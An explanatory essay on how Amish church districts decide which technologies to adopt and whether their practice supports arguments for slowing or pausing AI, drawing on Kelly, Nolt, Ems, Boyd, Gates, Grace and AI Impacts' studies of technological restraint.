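# The Amish way of choosing technology as a model for slowing or refusing AI

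## How Amish communities decide which technologies to use

The Amish are a Christian community of Swiss and Alsatian origin, known across North America for travelling by horse and buggy and avoiding cars, televisions and mains electricity. Members of each local church jointly allow, limit or forbid a technology for the whole congregation, often after watching somebody try it. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of Wired magazine, made the practice widely known in *Amish Hackers*, a 2009 essay on his blog The Technium, and in his 2010 book *What Technology Wants*. People who want to slow or refuse artificial intelligence now cite the Amish as evidence that a society can choose its technology. How well the example supports their case depends first on what the Amish do, and their practice is messier than the popular version suggests.

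Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) puts the Amish population of North America at 421,200 in June 2026, including children, up 32 percent since 2017. The count includes every group that travels by horse and buggy and excludes the few that drive cars. Most writing about Amish technology concerns the Old Order Amish, the traditional horse-and-buggy churches. The basic unit is the church district, a congregation of 20 to 40 households, and there are now 3,285 districts. They have no headquarters or national conference, as the historian Steven Nolt explains in *You hold the whole world in your hand*, but oral tradition and the wish to stay in fellowship with neighbouring congregations keep their practices roughly similar. But the sociologist Donald Kraybill counts 40 Amish affiliations, which often reach different conclusions about the same device, according to *Amish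 Community Not Anti-Technology, Just More Thoughtful*, an NPR story carried by Michigan Public.

Each district has its own Ordnung (German for "order"), the agreed rules its members live by. These rules are usually unwritten and cover clothing and leisure as well as machines. According to Elizabethtown College's *Regulations*, Old Order rules forbid members to own cars, televisions, radios or personal computers, or to draw electricity from public lines. Members promise at baptism to obey the Ordnung, and they reaffirm it twice a year, before the spring and autumn communion services.

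The Amish accept many modern technologies, though outsiders tend to take these prohibitions for a rejection of technology as such. They readily buy gas grills, shop tools and some modern farm equipment, according to Elizabethtown College's *Technology* (2013), and their mechanics build new machines to suit the rules. Kelly found disposable nappies, rollerblades and solar panels among them, as well as considerable enthusiasm for genetically modified corn. The corn illustrates their reasoning. An insect, the corn borer, weakens the stalks until they topple, and Amish farmers, who harvest partly by hand, have to pitch the broken ones into the thresher themselves. Planting a resistant variety spares them that labour and the purchase of a modern harvester, so a very new technology lets the family keep its old, debt-free equipment.

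### From trial to ruling

Kelly describes how a decision usually unfolds using a stock character named Ivan, who is always the first to try a new gadget. Ivan works out how the gadget might fit Amish life and asks his bishop for permission to use it. The bishop agrees, provided Ivan gives it up if the church decides that it is not helping him or is hurting other people. Ivan starts using it while his family, his neighbours and the bishops watch what happens. If all goes well, others adopt it. If not, the church restricts or bans it, and can still do so years later.

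In the original essay on The Technium, Kelly contrasts this procedure with the precautionary principle, which says people should hold a technology back until someone shows it is safe. He argues that the Amish let their enthusiasts go ahead until harm appears. Nolt seems to say the opposite, that the burden of proof always lies on those who want change. Both can be right, because trying a technology is fairly easy but getting formal approval is hard. The twice-yearly review of the Ordnung mostly reaffirms old custom, which leaves members plenty of room to experiment where no custom exists yet. They may push a boundary for months or years before the church either gets used to the result or asks them to pull back.

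Accounts differ on who gives that approval. In the Ivan story, the bishop does most of the deciding. The writer Howard Rheingold, who visited Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, for *Look Who's Talking* (1999), also calls the bishops' word binding, but adds that the Amish reach their decisions "quite consensually". According to Nolt, a bishop cannot decide for the church. A district's leaders are a bishop, two ministers and a deacon, all men, but every baptised man and woman has an equal vote. The bishop can still manage the agenda by putting off ratifying something new or by choosing to ignore it as it spreads.

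Lindsay Ems, a media scholar who did three years of fieldwork in Indiana, told Publishers Weekly in *Touring the Tech Adjacent World of the Amish* that communities develop the Ordnung democratically and vote on questions such as whether to allow cell phones. Kraybill gives leaders more weight in the final decision, telling Michigan Public that people try things out from the ground up and leaders ultimately determine what is acceptable. Ordinary members have a role in both accounts, though the balance between them and their leaders probably varies by district.

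The request for permission is the least reliable part of Ivan's account, since many members never ask. In *Critical Making*, Ems draws on interviews with 34 Amish business and church leaders. One of them, a minister she calls Noah, once bolted a gasoline engine to his corn picker when his neighbours still picked by horse and hand. He got into trouble for it, but he told her that everyone had an engine on theirs the next year. A harness maker in Pennsylvania told Rheingold that the business telephone won acceptance in a similar way, through "popular disobedience", as more and more shops installed one and the bishops did not stop them.

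Bishops can also lose disputes over technology. In the 1980s, members of a northern Indiana settlement wanted kerosene refrigerators, and some of their leaders objected. Many of the churches adopted the refrigerators anyway, one conservative bishop lost his position, and a small faction left for southern Michigan, according to a study by Dachang Cong that Ems summarises in *Amish Workarounds* (2014).

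The Amish don't have to run every trial themselves. CSPO's *We're becoming a bit more Amish* observes that they learn a lot by watching what a device does to other Americans. CSPO is the research centre of Jameson Wetmore, who studies Amish technology.

### What the churches want to protect

Rheingold reports that the bishops' main question about a new device is "Does it bring us together, or draw us apart?" Kelly writes that a technology must both strengthen family and community and help keep the Amish at a distance from the outside world. Wetmore (2007) argues for a slightly stricter standard in *Amish Technology*, that a technology must reinforce Amish tradition, culture and religion, not merely be compatible with them. According to a summary of his article by Peaceful Societies, he also finds that the Amish keep certain technologies because these mark them as different.

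Amish buggies look much alike and travel at about the same speed, 10 or 12 miles an hour, so nobody can use one to show off. Anyone who sees a buggy on the road also knows who is inside. A car would let its owner outdo the neighbours and spend Sunday in another town.

Nolt makes a better case for Amish technology policies than Kelly, who remarks that the Amish often have no logical reasons for them. Nolt argues that Amish churches see technology as dangerous because it makes individuals self-reliant, which explains rules that outsiders take for hypocrisy. A man who hires a neighbour to drive him somewhere still depends on the neighbour, so he is less self-reliant than if he owned a car. The churches therefore distinguish between using a thing and owning it, and Amish businesses have interpreted this distinction very loosely. Ems reports that Noah's company wanted computers after underpricing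 its goods and losing $200,000. A partner began buying them, until his father, a bishop who worked there, told them they could not go on like this. The company then gave the computers to an outside supplier on a handshake but kept them on its desks. Noah found the arrangement cumbersome and perhaps a bit silly. He also felt guilty about using the computers, and he agreed with Ems that the guilt might limit his use.

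Where a technology is used matters as much as who owns it. Schools have the strictest rules, and most use only a clock, a stove and a hand pump for water. Homes have the next strictest, and Nolt describes the limits as loosening further from the barn to the shop to distant building sites.

The source of power also matters. At a furniture works near Lancaster, Kelly saw a diesel engine drive a compressor that filled a large tank with air. Pipes carried the compressed air throughout the building to power saws, sanders and drills designed for electricity. The Amish call this "Amish electricity". It gives a workshop nearly everything the grid would, without the things the church worries about. One minister joked to Wetmore, in a remark that Peaceful Societies repeats, that nobody has yet worked out how to run a television from an air compressor. Kraybill calls such arrangements bargaining with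 technology, an alternative to accepting or rejecting it, as Front Porch Republic's *Steel-Manning the Amish* explains.

### The telephone

The Amish have bargained over the telephone for longer than over any other device. Some were early enthusiasts. In 1891 a Lancaster County newspaper reported that local farmers were talking to each other over eight or ten miles of barbed-wire fence, and by 1902 an Amish Mennonite farmer had linked fifteen homesteads by telephone, according to Miller's *Technological Prudence* (2011), which draws on Diane Zimmerman Umble's history of the telephone among the Amish and Mennonites. The churches made no ruling for years, but in 1910 the Old Order Amish of Lancaster County banned telephones from the home, and families who had them disconnected the service. The dispute was bitter, and according to Rheingold the telephone was the main issue in a split that took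 a fifth of the members out of the church.

The Amish usually explain the telephone ban with a story about gossip, in which a woman on a shared party line overheard two others talking about her. Rheingold reports that Umble traced the story to a 1986 memoir by an Old Order man born in 1897. He was a boy at the time of the event, and the memoir was published 76 years later. The story may well be true, but it is better evidence of how the Amish justify the rule today than of why they made it. Umble concluded that anecdotes strongly influence these decisions.

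The ban was a problem when a family needed to call a doctor or a vet. Families began to share a telephone, housed in a wooden shanty at the end of a lane or the edge of a field, and by 1950 most Old Order districts had adjusted their Ordnung to permit this. The telephones were deliberately inconvenient to reach. "If you walk a quarter mile, you don't use it as much," a young Amish man told Miller.

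Mobile phones upset the compromise. Nolt writes that Amish building contractors began using them in the early 1990s because they were working on new housing developments that had no telephone lines yet. According to an anecdote Kelly passes on, two ministers who also worked as contractors were the first to ask permission. Their bishops were reluctant and proposed that the phones stay in the hired drivers' vans, which would then serve as phone shanties. The community watched and saw no great harm, and other early adopters followed.

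Cell phones then caused two problems for the churches. Umble pointed out to Rheingold that a telephone wire had shown the whole neighbourhood who had a phone, but nobody could see a phone in a pocket. From about 2007, cell phones also gave users access to the internet, which the churches had already ruled out for its worldliness and its links with television and video games. Nolt thinks much of the Amish world would gradually have accepted cell phones if they had stayed simple telephones.

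One settlement that Ems visited sent out about 100 construction crews a day, and its ministers wanted members to give up the cell phones that many already had. The alternative was the "black-box phone", which she describes in *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*. It is an ordinary landline telephone connected to the cellular network through a box and powered from a vehicle's cigarette lighter. The version she saw was carried in a plywood case. A crew shares the phone, everyone nearby can hear the call, and it cannot send texts or open web pages. Nolt found similar boxes in Illinois, Indiana and Pennsylvania, in districts where members had given up their cell phones in exchange.

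In that case, people together gave up something they had already started to use, but this is far from universal. Ems repeatedly met people who owned a cell phone although their church had a rule against it. She takes this as a sign that members are free to adapt in conversation with their families and churches, not that they are exploiting loopholes. She may be right, but a rule is also hard to keep when nobody can catch you breaking it, as CSPO notes of phones in particular. Cell phones have been fairly common around Shipshewana, Indiana, for years, while Nolt reports that the ultraconservative Swartzentruber Amish of upstate New York will not speak into a telephone at all and ask their neighbours to make calls for them.

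### Credit cards, and Kelly's summary

A few Amish got credit cards, presumably for business, and over time the local bishops noticed overspending and crippling interest payments. Relatives had to help the farmers recover, which shows why a church would treat one man's borrowing as its own concern. After a trial period, the elders ruled against the cards. Kelly, who tells the story, names no district or year, so it is unclear from this account how widely the cards were refused.

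From cases like these Kelly draws four features of the Amish method:

1. The Amish are selective, and are not afraid to refuse new things.
2. They judge a new thing by experience instead of theory, letting early adopters go first under watchful eyes.
3. They have criteria: family, community, and distance from the outside world.
4. They choose as a community, which shapes and enforces the direction that technology takes.

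He softened the first of these between essay and book. In the essay, on The Technium, the Amish "ban more than they adopt" and their default answer to new technology is "no". In the book, a year later, they "ignore more than they adopt" and the default is "not yet". The later wording better fits how the Amish handled the telephone, and it matches Nolt's account of long experiments without formal approval.

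Kelly says his impression is that the Amish live about 50 years behind everyone else, adopting a technology once it is cheap and stable and its drawbacks are clear. He bases this on his visits and on a chart in the book *Living Without Electricity*. Fifty years is too short for cars and grid power, neither of which the Old Order has accepted in a century. It is much too long for mobile phones, which Amish contractors were using in the early 1990s, before most other Americans had bought one. Adoption has also sped up. More Amish now run businesses instead of farms, Michigan Public reports, and businesses keep running into problems that devices are sold to solve.

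## What writers on AI take from the Amish example

Writers on AI use the Amish to support three claims, often without separating them. The first is that adoption is not inevitable, because the Amish have turned down useful technologies and thrived. The second is that people can choose technologies by deciding what they value and then judging each tool by it. The third is that some people can opt out and live away from the technological frontier while everyone else carries on.

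These claims have very different consequences for AI. A university could follow the method faithfully and still buy every AI product on the market. The opt-out assumes that others will keep advancing AI. Only the existence proof bears directly on an AI pause, a proposed halt to the development of more capable AI, usually by law or treaty. It also seems to be the claim that writers on AI least often use the Amish to support.

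### The method at home and at work

*The Amish, and Strategic Norms around Technology* (2019), a post by Raemon on LessWrong, a forum known for its discussions of AI risk, gives an early version of the method but never mentions AI. Raemon came away from David Friedman's *Legal Systems Very Different From Ours* thinking that the Amish ask what a technology will do to their culture. A space heater in the living room is fine because it draws the family together, while central heating lets everyone go to their own rooms. Some communities allow tractors only without rubber tyres, which makes them good for tilling fields but bad for driving around. Raemon is not very confident the Amish would accept this description.

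Raemon wanted his own household to have limits like those at a monastery where people he knew had stayed. After nine in the evening, they could either read or go to bed, while his housemates tended to stay up until one or two playing Minecraft. He listed the obstacles. An Amish shopkeeper who closes on Sundays loses no trade because the other shops close too, but Raemon's own ten o'clock bedtime failed "horribly" because he kept going to events that lasted until midnight. People also differ in how much structure suits them, partly for biological reasons. He concluded that the best places to experiment were individuals, households and small organisations, where a few people can agree or one can decide, and that the rules should not need cooperation from anyone outside. For example, a household might switch off its internet at 10 pm.

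This advice is sensible but far removed from AI policy. One commenter said the post changed how they thought about relating to technology "as a society", a much larger scale than Raemon recommends.

Ethan Zuckerman, an internet scholar, applies the method to academic work in Prospect's *The Amish approach to AI* (2024). He gave NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions from documents the user supplies, a long article by his lab on the size of YouTube. It produced a well-written abstract and a ten-minute podcast with two hosts and cheesy jokes. When he asked it whether snakes are amphibians, it replied that its documents were about social media. Zuckerman had been warning students not to trust ChatGPT for accuracy, but he would have given a graduate student a reasonably high grade for NotebookLM's literature reviews, and he was "more than a little scared".

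Zuckerman thought first of the Luddites, the English workers who smashed machines that threatened their livelihoods, and then, drawing on Kelly, of the Amish. He wants academics to learn the Amish habit of evaluating technology before adopting it. His essay defends the Luddites only briefly, although the Berkman Klein Center's notice, *The Amish approach to AI* (2024), describes it as a call to revalue them.

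For Zuckerman, whether academics should adopt NotebookLM depends on what scholars are for. The tool may be indispensable if their job is to produce as much knowledge as possible, but if they must also teach people to read carefully and synthesise, it may leave the next generation worse at both. Zuckerman leaves the question open, and he can't settle it with the Amish method. The Amish can judge a telephone against their values because they largely agree on those values, and a university may not. He ends by asking whether scholars and writers have any hope of slowing AI, and whether they can have "an Amish-inspired conversation" about what they want from it. Since he also calls AI "entirely unavoidable", he gives the existence proof little support.

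### Boyd and Amistics

Brian Boyd takes the method furthest in *Why We Need Amistics for AI*, a summer 2024 essay in The New Atlantis. The word "Amistics" comes from Neal Stephenson's 2015 novel *Seveneves*, where it means a culture's choices about which technologies to make part of its life. In the novel, all cultures make such choices, "frequently without being consciously aware that they had made collective choices". On Boyd's reading, the Amish stand out because they know they are choosing.

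Boyd thinks Americans approach technology backwards, letting it spread and then developing an "ethics of" it once the damage is visible, as they did with smartphones and teenagers. He would start with the life people want and then choose tools to suit it. Zuckerman makes a similar argument, but Boyd spends most of his essay on who should decide, which Zuckerman doesn't address.

The usual answer in AI ethics is "humanity". OpenAI, for instance, states in its charter that its primary duty is to humanity. Boyd calls this approach assimilation, after the Borg, the *Star Trek* villains who absorb every people they meet, but he takes its best version seriously. The Meaning Alignment Institute, with funding from OpenAI, had a chatbot interview 500 people about how ChatGPT should answer hard moral questions, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The chatbot kept probing until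 it reached a value the person recognised as basic, and participants then voted on which of two values was wiser in a given situation. About 89 percent agreed that the process had represented their value fairly, even if others had not ranked it the wisest.

Boyd calls this an admirable accomplishment but, following the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, objects that power lies with whoever picks the options. In one of the institute's examples, a parent tells the chatbot that their son hates taking Ritalin and is bored at school. The chatbot suggests asking the doctor about changes and the boy what a good day at school would look like. Boyd says he might tell a fellow father to take the boy out of that school. He doubts OpenAI would let ChatGPT give such advice, given the criticism it would attract.

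Boyd also objects to critics who claim to speak for the oppressed against the AI companies, because anyone who wins that fight gains authority and becomes open to the same attack. His preferred "we" is a community small enough to share values and large enough to have some effect, such as a congregation or a group of like-minded parents. His best example is smartphones. Parents find it much easier to resist the complaint that everyone else has one when their child's friends do not. One family cannot arrange that alone, but several can if they agree. Communities would reach different answers about AI, as Amish churches do about telephones, and Boyd wants them to tolerate each other's choices.

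This puts Boyd at odds with one of the best-known demands for a halt. In *Time* magazine in March 2023, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky warned that everyone would die if development continued, and concluded, "Shut it down." Boyd groups Yudkowsky with the companies he opposes because both speak for the whole human race. Boyd argues that nobody has the legal authority to shut AI down, so stating the problem this way keeps him and his community from considering what they want from AI and what they can do about it.

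Boyd has a point that Yudkowsky doesn't help parents and teachers decide whether a child should use a chatbot for homework. His legal point is weaker because governments can ban technologies even if no private citizen can shut down AI development. Boyd himself wants governments to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision.

He would ban these weapons entirely. Since he and his readers cannot halt what he calls the military–industrial complex, he suggests pressing elected representatives for partial measures. Under one such rule, AI could target tanks and planes but not people, and he thinks the major powers could recognise this as mutually beneficial. He cites Paul Scharre, an expert on AI weaponry, and points to the international restrictions on chemical weapons as a precedent. Amish practice does not provide one, because an Ordnung binds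 only people who have promised to keep it.

Boyd also acknowledges that his proposal has a gap, because some decisions need a community that does not exist. ChatGPT is open to potentially everyone, and a school superintendent may answer to too many groups to have a coherent view of what education is for. He concedes that some of the most fundamental decisions about AI may be impossible while American politics is in such a bad state. He finds some hope in federalism and in the Catholic principle of subsidiarity, which favours making decisions as locally as possible.

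Boyd's other remedy is more AI, which is surprising in an essay inspired by the Amish. He wants researchers to build several systems, each grounded in a single tradition, perhaps Orthodox Judaism or classical liberalism, instead of trying to build one morally wise system for everybody. Human representatives of the traditions could guide conversations between the systems. Boyd wants people to refuse some uses of AI, but his essay is a poor source for citing the Amish in favour of a general pause.

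### Gates and the opt-out

Bill Gates became the most famous advocate of opting out in October 2026, when he appeared on *Decoder*, a podcast from The Verge. Amanda Harding of The Daily Wire quotes him as predicting that robots will build houses, grow food and perform surgery "if we don't choose to massively slow down or stop". He said people would then have real choices, and pointed to groups, "not large groups, but like the Amish", that do not live at the frontier. "A lot of humanity may choose not to live at the technological frontier", he added. The reasons he gave were what people get from helping each other and from coming up with unique ideas.

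TMZ's *Bill Gates Predicts Some People Will Reject A.I. for Amish Lifestyle* (2026) suggests that people might let AI do some jobs but go on cooking, looking after children, making art and playing sports themselves, even where a machine would do better. This is selective use rather than the rejection described in the headline, so it is fairly close to what the Amish do. The leap from small groups to "a lot of humanity" is harder to accept, because the Amish show that a small minority can live this way but are little evidence of how many others would want to.

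Gates's opt-out also begins after somebody has built the machines, so it is not an argument for a pause. He discussed a pause separately in the same interview, without mentioning the Amish, according to the Chinese translation of selected passages in Huxiu's *比尔·盖茨最新访谈* (2026). He would support a global slowdown if a workable agreement could ensure that countries slowed together, but he had seen no feasible proposal. He asked whether other countries would agree, and whether inspectors could check computing power and models across borders as they check the production of nuclear weapons. For now, he wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models.

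### What pause advocates cite instead

People who argue for slowing AI do cite examples of technologies being restrained, but they seem to draw them from places other than the Amish. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) argues that "people make real choices about technology" and that the economic forces pushing them are weaker than most people think. She lists valuable technologies that safety or ethical concerns have held back, including nuclear energy, geoengineering and human cloning. She notes that US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Human genetic modification is an especially useful example for her because many countries barely pursue it, even though it could make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to hold back.

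Grace never mentions the Amish. She comes closest when she describes how people coordinate without treaties. She observes that hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes in the street, even among those who find them more attractive than modern dress, because it is "not done". Amish churches also rely partly on unwritten custom to coordinate their members' behaviour.

Grace shares Boyd's irritation with loose talk of "we". She complains that people who say "we" cannot slow AI down usually mean the United States or the AI safety community, and forget that somebody else might be able to. If only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, then China is in a great position to propose that both countries do so. Boyd wants people to work within a smaller group that can decide something, while Grace wants them to look beyond their own group for whoever can act. Grace's advice is more useful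 for a pause, which would have to cover developers in more than one community.

Nate Sharpe (2025) leaves the Amish out of the section headed "Existence Proofs For Restraint" in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, by which he means AI that matches the smartest humans in essentially every domain and is faster and cheaper to employ. His examples of restraint include the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, the 1975 convention against biological weapons, the bans on human cloning, and the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists drew up safety guidelines for their own genetic experiments after pausing some of them. Sharpe does mention one society that tried to hold technology back on its own, Tokugawa Japan, but as a warning that isolated restraint often means falling behind.

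The Amish could fill a gap in that list. Sharpe admits that biological weapons and atmospheric tests were easier to give up because they offered no direct economic reward, and that the rewards of AGI might be far greater. The Old Order Amish turned down cars and mains electricity even though both were very useful. But the limits in Sharpe's examples apply to the people who make or test a technology, whereas Amish rules apply only to church members.

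### The argument for a pause

None of these writers argues from the Amish all the way to a pause, but somebody who wanted to could put the case together from what they say. It would need to get from small churches to whole societies, and from using a technology to building one. At its strongest, it would go like this:

1. The Amish choose their technologies collectively.
2. Their refusals last.
3. Larger societies could do likewise.
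4. What holds for using a technology also holds for building it.
5. So societies can choose not to build some AI.

The conclusion is limited to "some AI" because the Amish are selective about technology. A society could ban autonomous weapons, as Boyd wants, and still let its scholars use NotebookLM. The conclusion is also only about what societies can do, so anyone calling for a pause would still have to show that the AI is dangerous enough to justify one.

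## Whether a large and divided society could refuse a technology together

Kelly was not sure that anyone else could use the Amish method. In *Lessons of Amish Hackers*, a chapter of *What Technology Wants*, he writes that non-Amish people are good at trying new things but bad at social relinquishing, his term for giving them up together. Social relinquishing relies on mutual support, and he thinks it "very difficult for a pluralistic society". As of 2010, he had seen no evidence of it outside Amish communities.

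The Old Order Amish churches have together refused cars and mains electricity for about a century, but they have kinds of support that a country lacks.

### What holds a refusal in place

A church district is small, and its members worship in one another's homes, so anyone who breaks a rule soon has to worship alongside the people who keep it. Kelly credits much of the Amish success to refusing as a group, because refusing a popular technology is much easier when all your peers refuse it too. Amish families won't move to a region without other Amish until enough households agree to go with them.

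The Amish also share a faith that makes limits meaningful. Nolt explains that they see giving up the self to God, the church and other people as a mark of Christian faithfulness. In 2014 an Amish businessman who had given up his cell phone spoke to young people in Lancaster County about the dangers of the internet. He said it would be easy to tell them to keep the Lord in their hearts and make good choices, but that individuals cannot reliably make good choices alone. Few Americans outside such churches would accept that as a reason to let their neighbours choose their phones.

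The rules formally bind only people who promised as adults to keep them. Before baptism, many teenagers go through rumspringa, a period in which they may dress like outsiders, buy a car and go to parties. David, a buggy maker's 18-year-old son, told Kelly that if the bishops ever gave up buggies, he would buy a black Ford with a V8 engine. But when he was deciding whether to join the church, he could not imagine his future children growing up without restrictions.

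Leaving after baptism is hard. The church may excommunicate a member who breaks the baptismal vow and will not repent. Relatives and neighbours then shun that person by limiting their dealings with them, which Ems says can be devastating. Amish schooling also stops after the eighth grade, so people who leave start again with few qualifications.

Elizabethtown College puts the share of Amish children who join the church at 85 percent or more in 2026. Cory Anderson, a demographer at Penn State who analysed data on more than 263,000 Amish people, said that about 85 percent of those born Amish remain and that even fewer seem to have left recently. Departure rates vary between communities, according to Elizabethtown College's *Population Growth*. An Amish man whom Kelly calls Leon said that only two or three of his 300 or so friends in the church had left, and they had joined a slightly less strict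 church.

These figures are good evidence that Amish refusals can last across generations, but weaker evidence of what anybody else would choose. Anderson found only 154 people who had joined the Amish from outside in the past 70 or 80 years. The population grows because Amish women have about six children each and most of those children stay. A country that wanted to give up a technology would have to ask people who grew up without such rules to accept them, and almost nobody like that has chosen to become Amish.

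Boyd concedes that the "we" his proposal needs is often missing. He argues in The New Atlantis that people must build it, mainly by restoring communities and traditions that he thinks need restoring anyway. This would be slow, and it would produce many groups that could each decide for themselves, but a national refusal needs one decision that covers all of them.

Some Hasidic Jewish communities also restrict smartphones. KOTA's *America mocked the Amish and other groups over technology* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that such restrictions look less backward now that Meta has agreed to pay up to $17 billion to settle claims that its platforms harmed children. Because Hasidic communities are also close-knit and religious, their restrictions don't show that a mixed society could refuse a technology together, even though they look like the evidence Kelly was hoping to find outside the Amish.

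### What a bishop can see

Even a united church has trouble enforcing a rule when nobody can see who is breaking it. The blog Computational Complexity's *The Amish and Cell Phones* (2007) points out that bishops could enforce decisions about power lines, telephone wires and cars, which need roads. They have much less control over a device that one person can use without the community's permission. A rule that allows phones for business but not for gossip is also hard to police. Peaceful Societies (2007) reports one Amish man's estimate that at least half the Amish in Lancaster County had personal phones.

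In *Tech-savvy Amish*, a review of Ems's book in Anabaptist World, the historian David Weaver-Zercher describes what he calls "The Unspoken Deal", in which ministers preach against cell phones and computers but do little to stop business owners from using them unless somebody forces the issue. The owners in turn keep the devices out of the way, strip them down, or have non-Amish employees operate them. Smartphones are harder for a bishop to police than cars, because he cannot tell whether a man who says he has put his phone away has simply hidden it.

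The businessman in Lancaster County thought the internet-connected phone did damage more serious than broken rules. In Nolt's summary, it undermines the church's ability to judge technology at all, because it hides each person's choices, and members can't watch a trial they don't know about.

Amish refusals last mainly when the technology is large and public, such as cars and power lines, but AI is much easier to hide.

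### ChatGPT in Holmes County

The best account of how the Amish are responding to AI is Erik German's *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (New York Magazine, 2026). German visited Holmes County, Ohio, which has the highest concentration of Amish people of any US county, and met several members of the Wengerd family. Daniel Wengerd, an Old Order minister, had used ChatGPT to help write his wife a Valentine's note. She found it so eloquent that she asked whether he had written it himself.

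Most of the use German found was more mundane, with Amish businessmen asking chatbots to help with emails, contracts and spreadsheets. Dupré reports in *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT* that Ian Wengerd, whose metal-fabrication company employs about 30 people, said he would have to close if he had only a fax machine and voicemail. None of the people German interviewed used a smartphone. They went online through Christian filtering services, almost always at work.

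Lewis Wengerd, who is 21 and works for a concrete contractor, needed to research an excavating machine but had no good access to a computer. His church bans smartphones, so he used his flip phone to call 1-800-CHATGPT, which lets callers talk to the chatbot. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* quotes his advice to German: "You ought to try it. It's pretty neat." He seems to have broken no rule, because his church's ban was on smartphones and he could reach the chatbot on a phone it allowed.

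Other churches have different rules. Daniel Wengerd's congregation forbids smartphones and social media but permits e-bikes, flip phones, solar power and filtered internet access. Churches have disagreed even about a word processor with no internet connection, which Allen Hoover, a horse-and-buggy Mennonite, designed for Amish and similar customers. People queued to see it at a trade fair in Lancaster County, but some communities banned it because it was too much like a computer, Hoover told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He guesses that he sells 400 a year.

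German's headline overstates how far AI has spread. Marcus Yoder of the Amish and Mennonite Heritage Center estimates that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County have access to the web, and that fewer than 10 percent of those have tried generative AI. In a settlement of about 40,000 people, that would be fewer than 2,000. The rest have not necessarily refused AI together. Many can't easily reach it because their churches restricted the internet years ago, and Amish America expects that the churches still have to work out what to do about AI itself.

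Amish churches judge each device by what it will do to the community, so a chatbot in the office may be less of a threat than a television at home. John Wengerd, a 19-year-old chicken salesman, told German that he can't lie in bed asking a chatbot questions. "When I go home, I'm riding a horse or feeding chickens," he said. Some readers saw hypocrisy. Ethics Alarms' *Amish Integrity?* argues that nobody can take seriously a church that accepts chatbots while rejecting mains electricity, television and cars, and compares its rules to those of a game whose players make them up as they go along. The post assumes that the Amish regard technology as corrupting in itself, and the charge would be fair if they did.

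Kelly adds that other people's choices about technology look just as odd when somebody writes them down. He knew a science-fiction writer who surfed the web but did not use email, and a friend who had a phone but no television. The Amish, by contrast, make such choices as a group.

The charge has more force against members who secretly keep smartphones that their church forbids. Ems sees such discretion as a way of respecting shared values. Weaver-Zercher replies that this is a little like being told that his son respects his values because he breaks the rules only when his father isn't looking. His objection seems right, and it matters for the argument about AI because a person who quietly ignores a common decision is choosing alone, as consumers do everywhere else.

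### Kelly's forty prohibitions

Kelly doubted that whole societies could refuse a technology for long, and wrote that technologies "can be postponed but not stopped". To check this, he looked for every large-scale prohibition of the past 1,000 years, counting official bans on a specific technology by a culture, religious group or nation, and found about 40. A few lasted for centuries, such as Ming China's ban on ships of exploration, but he plotted each ban's duration against the year it began and concluded that bans were getting shorter.

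The chart has a serious flaw. It includes only bans that have ended, so recent bans have to look short. A ban that began in 1960 could appear only if it had ended by 2010, when the book came out, and so could have lasted at most 50 years.

Suppose that nothing about bans has ever changed, and that in every period half of them last 20 years and half last 200. Somebody who drew Kelly's chart in 2010 would get these results:

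| Year the bans began | Bans that had ended by 2010 | Average duration on the chart |
|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 20-year and 200-year bans | 110 years |
| 1800 | 20-year and 200-year bans | 110 years |
| 1900 | 20-year bans only | 20 years |

The average falls from 110 years to 20, even though bans last as long as they ever did. A sound survey would include the bans still in force and how long each had lasted so far. Bans may really have become shorter, as Kelly thinks, because new products now replace old ones quickly, but his chart cannot establish this.

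The omission removes some of the most relevant cases. Many countries outlawed the cloning of human babies after scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997. A ban passed in 1998 could have appeared on the chart only if it had failed within 12 years. The Amish refusal of cars could not appear either, because it has never ended.

The older data are also shaky. Kelly first published the survey on his blog, The Technium, in *The Futility of Prohibition* (2006), where he says that Japan outlawed guns for a century. In the book, he says the same ban lasted three centuries, which makes it one of the longest he found.

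The flaw does not affect Kelly's other argument, that a technology banned in one place will often thrive in another, as Arabic numerals did in the rest of Italy after Florence forbade its bankers to use them in 1299. This is a good reason to doubt that local bans can eliminate a technology everywhere, but Florence could still refuse one for itself. And if bans only postpone a technology, that is no objection to a pause, since a pause is meant to postpone it.

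### Restraint without a shared faith

Large societies have held back some valuable technologies without anything like Amish cohesion. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back for ethical reasons or because it would harm others. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, has studied three of these cases in detail, and his colleague Korzekwa (2023) draws lessons from them in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*.

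One case is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines into use more than a month sooner, saving many thousands of lives and billions or even trillions of dollars. Yet nobody ran one for a covid vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. Korzekwa thinks regulators' incentives help explain this kind of caution, because people blame them for approving something that goes badly, but hardly anyone blames them for blocking something that would have gone well.

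Nuclear power shows how restraint can build on itself. Safety oversight in the United States made plants about ten times as expensive to build, according to Korzekwa. From around 1970, regulation and public opposition led companies to build fewer plants. Engineers therefore had fewer chances to learn to build them cheaply, and the high costs discouraged further building. Other countries went further, and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists Italy's referendum of 1987 and Germany's decision in 2011 to shut its reactors.

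Geoengineering has been held back mostly without laws, so Kelly's survey of official bans would miss it. The best-known proposal is to spray particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at roughly a thousand times as much by mid-century. Most climate scientists opposed research on it, which made funding hard to get, and environmental groups campaigned against particular experiments. The taboo weakened in 2006, when Paul Crutzen, an influential climate scientist, published a paper on the idea. Within two years the number of such papers had risen more than twentyfold.

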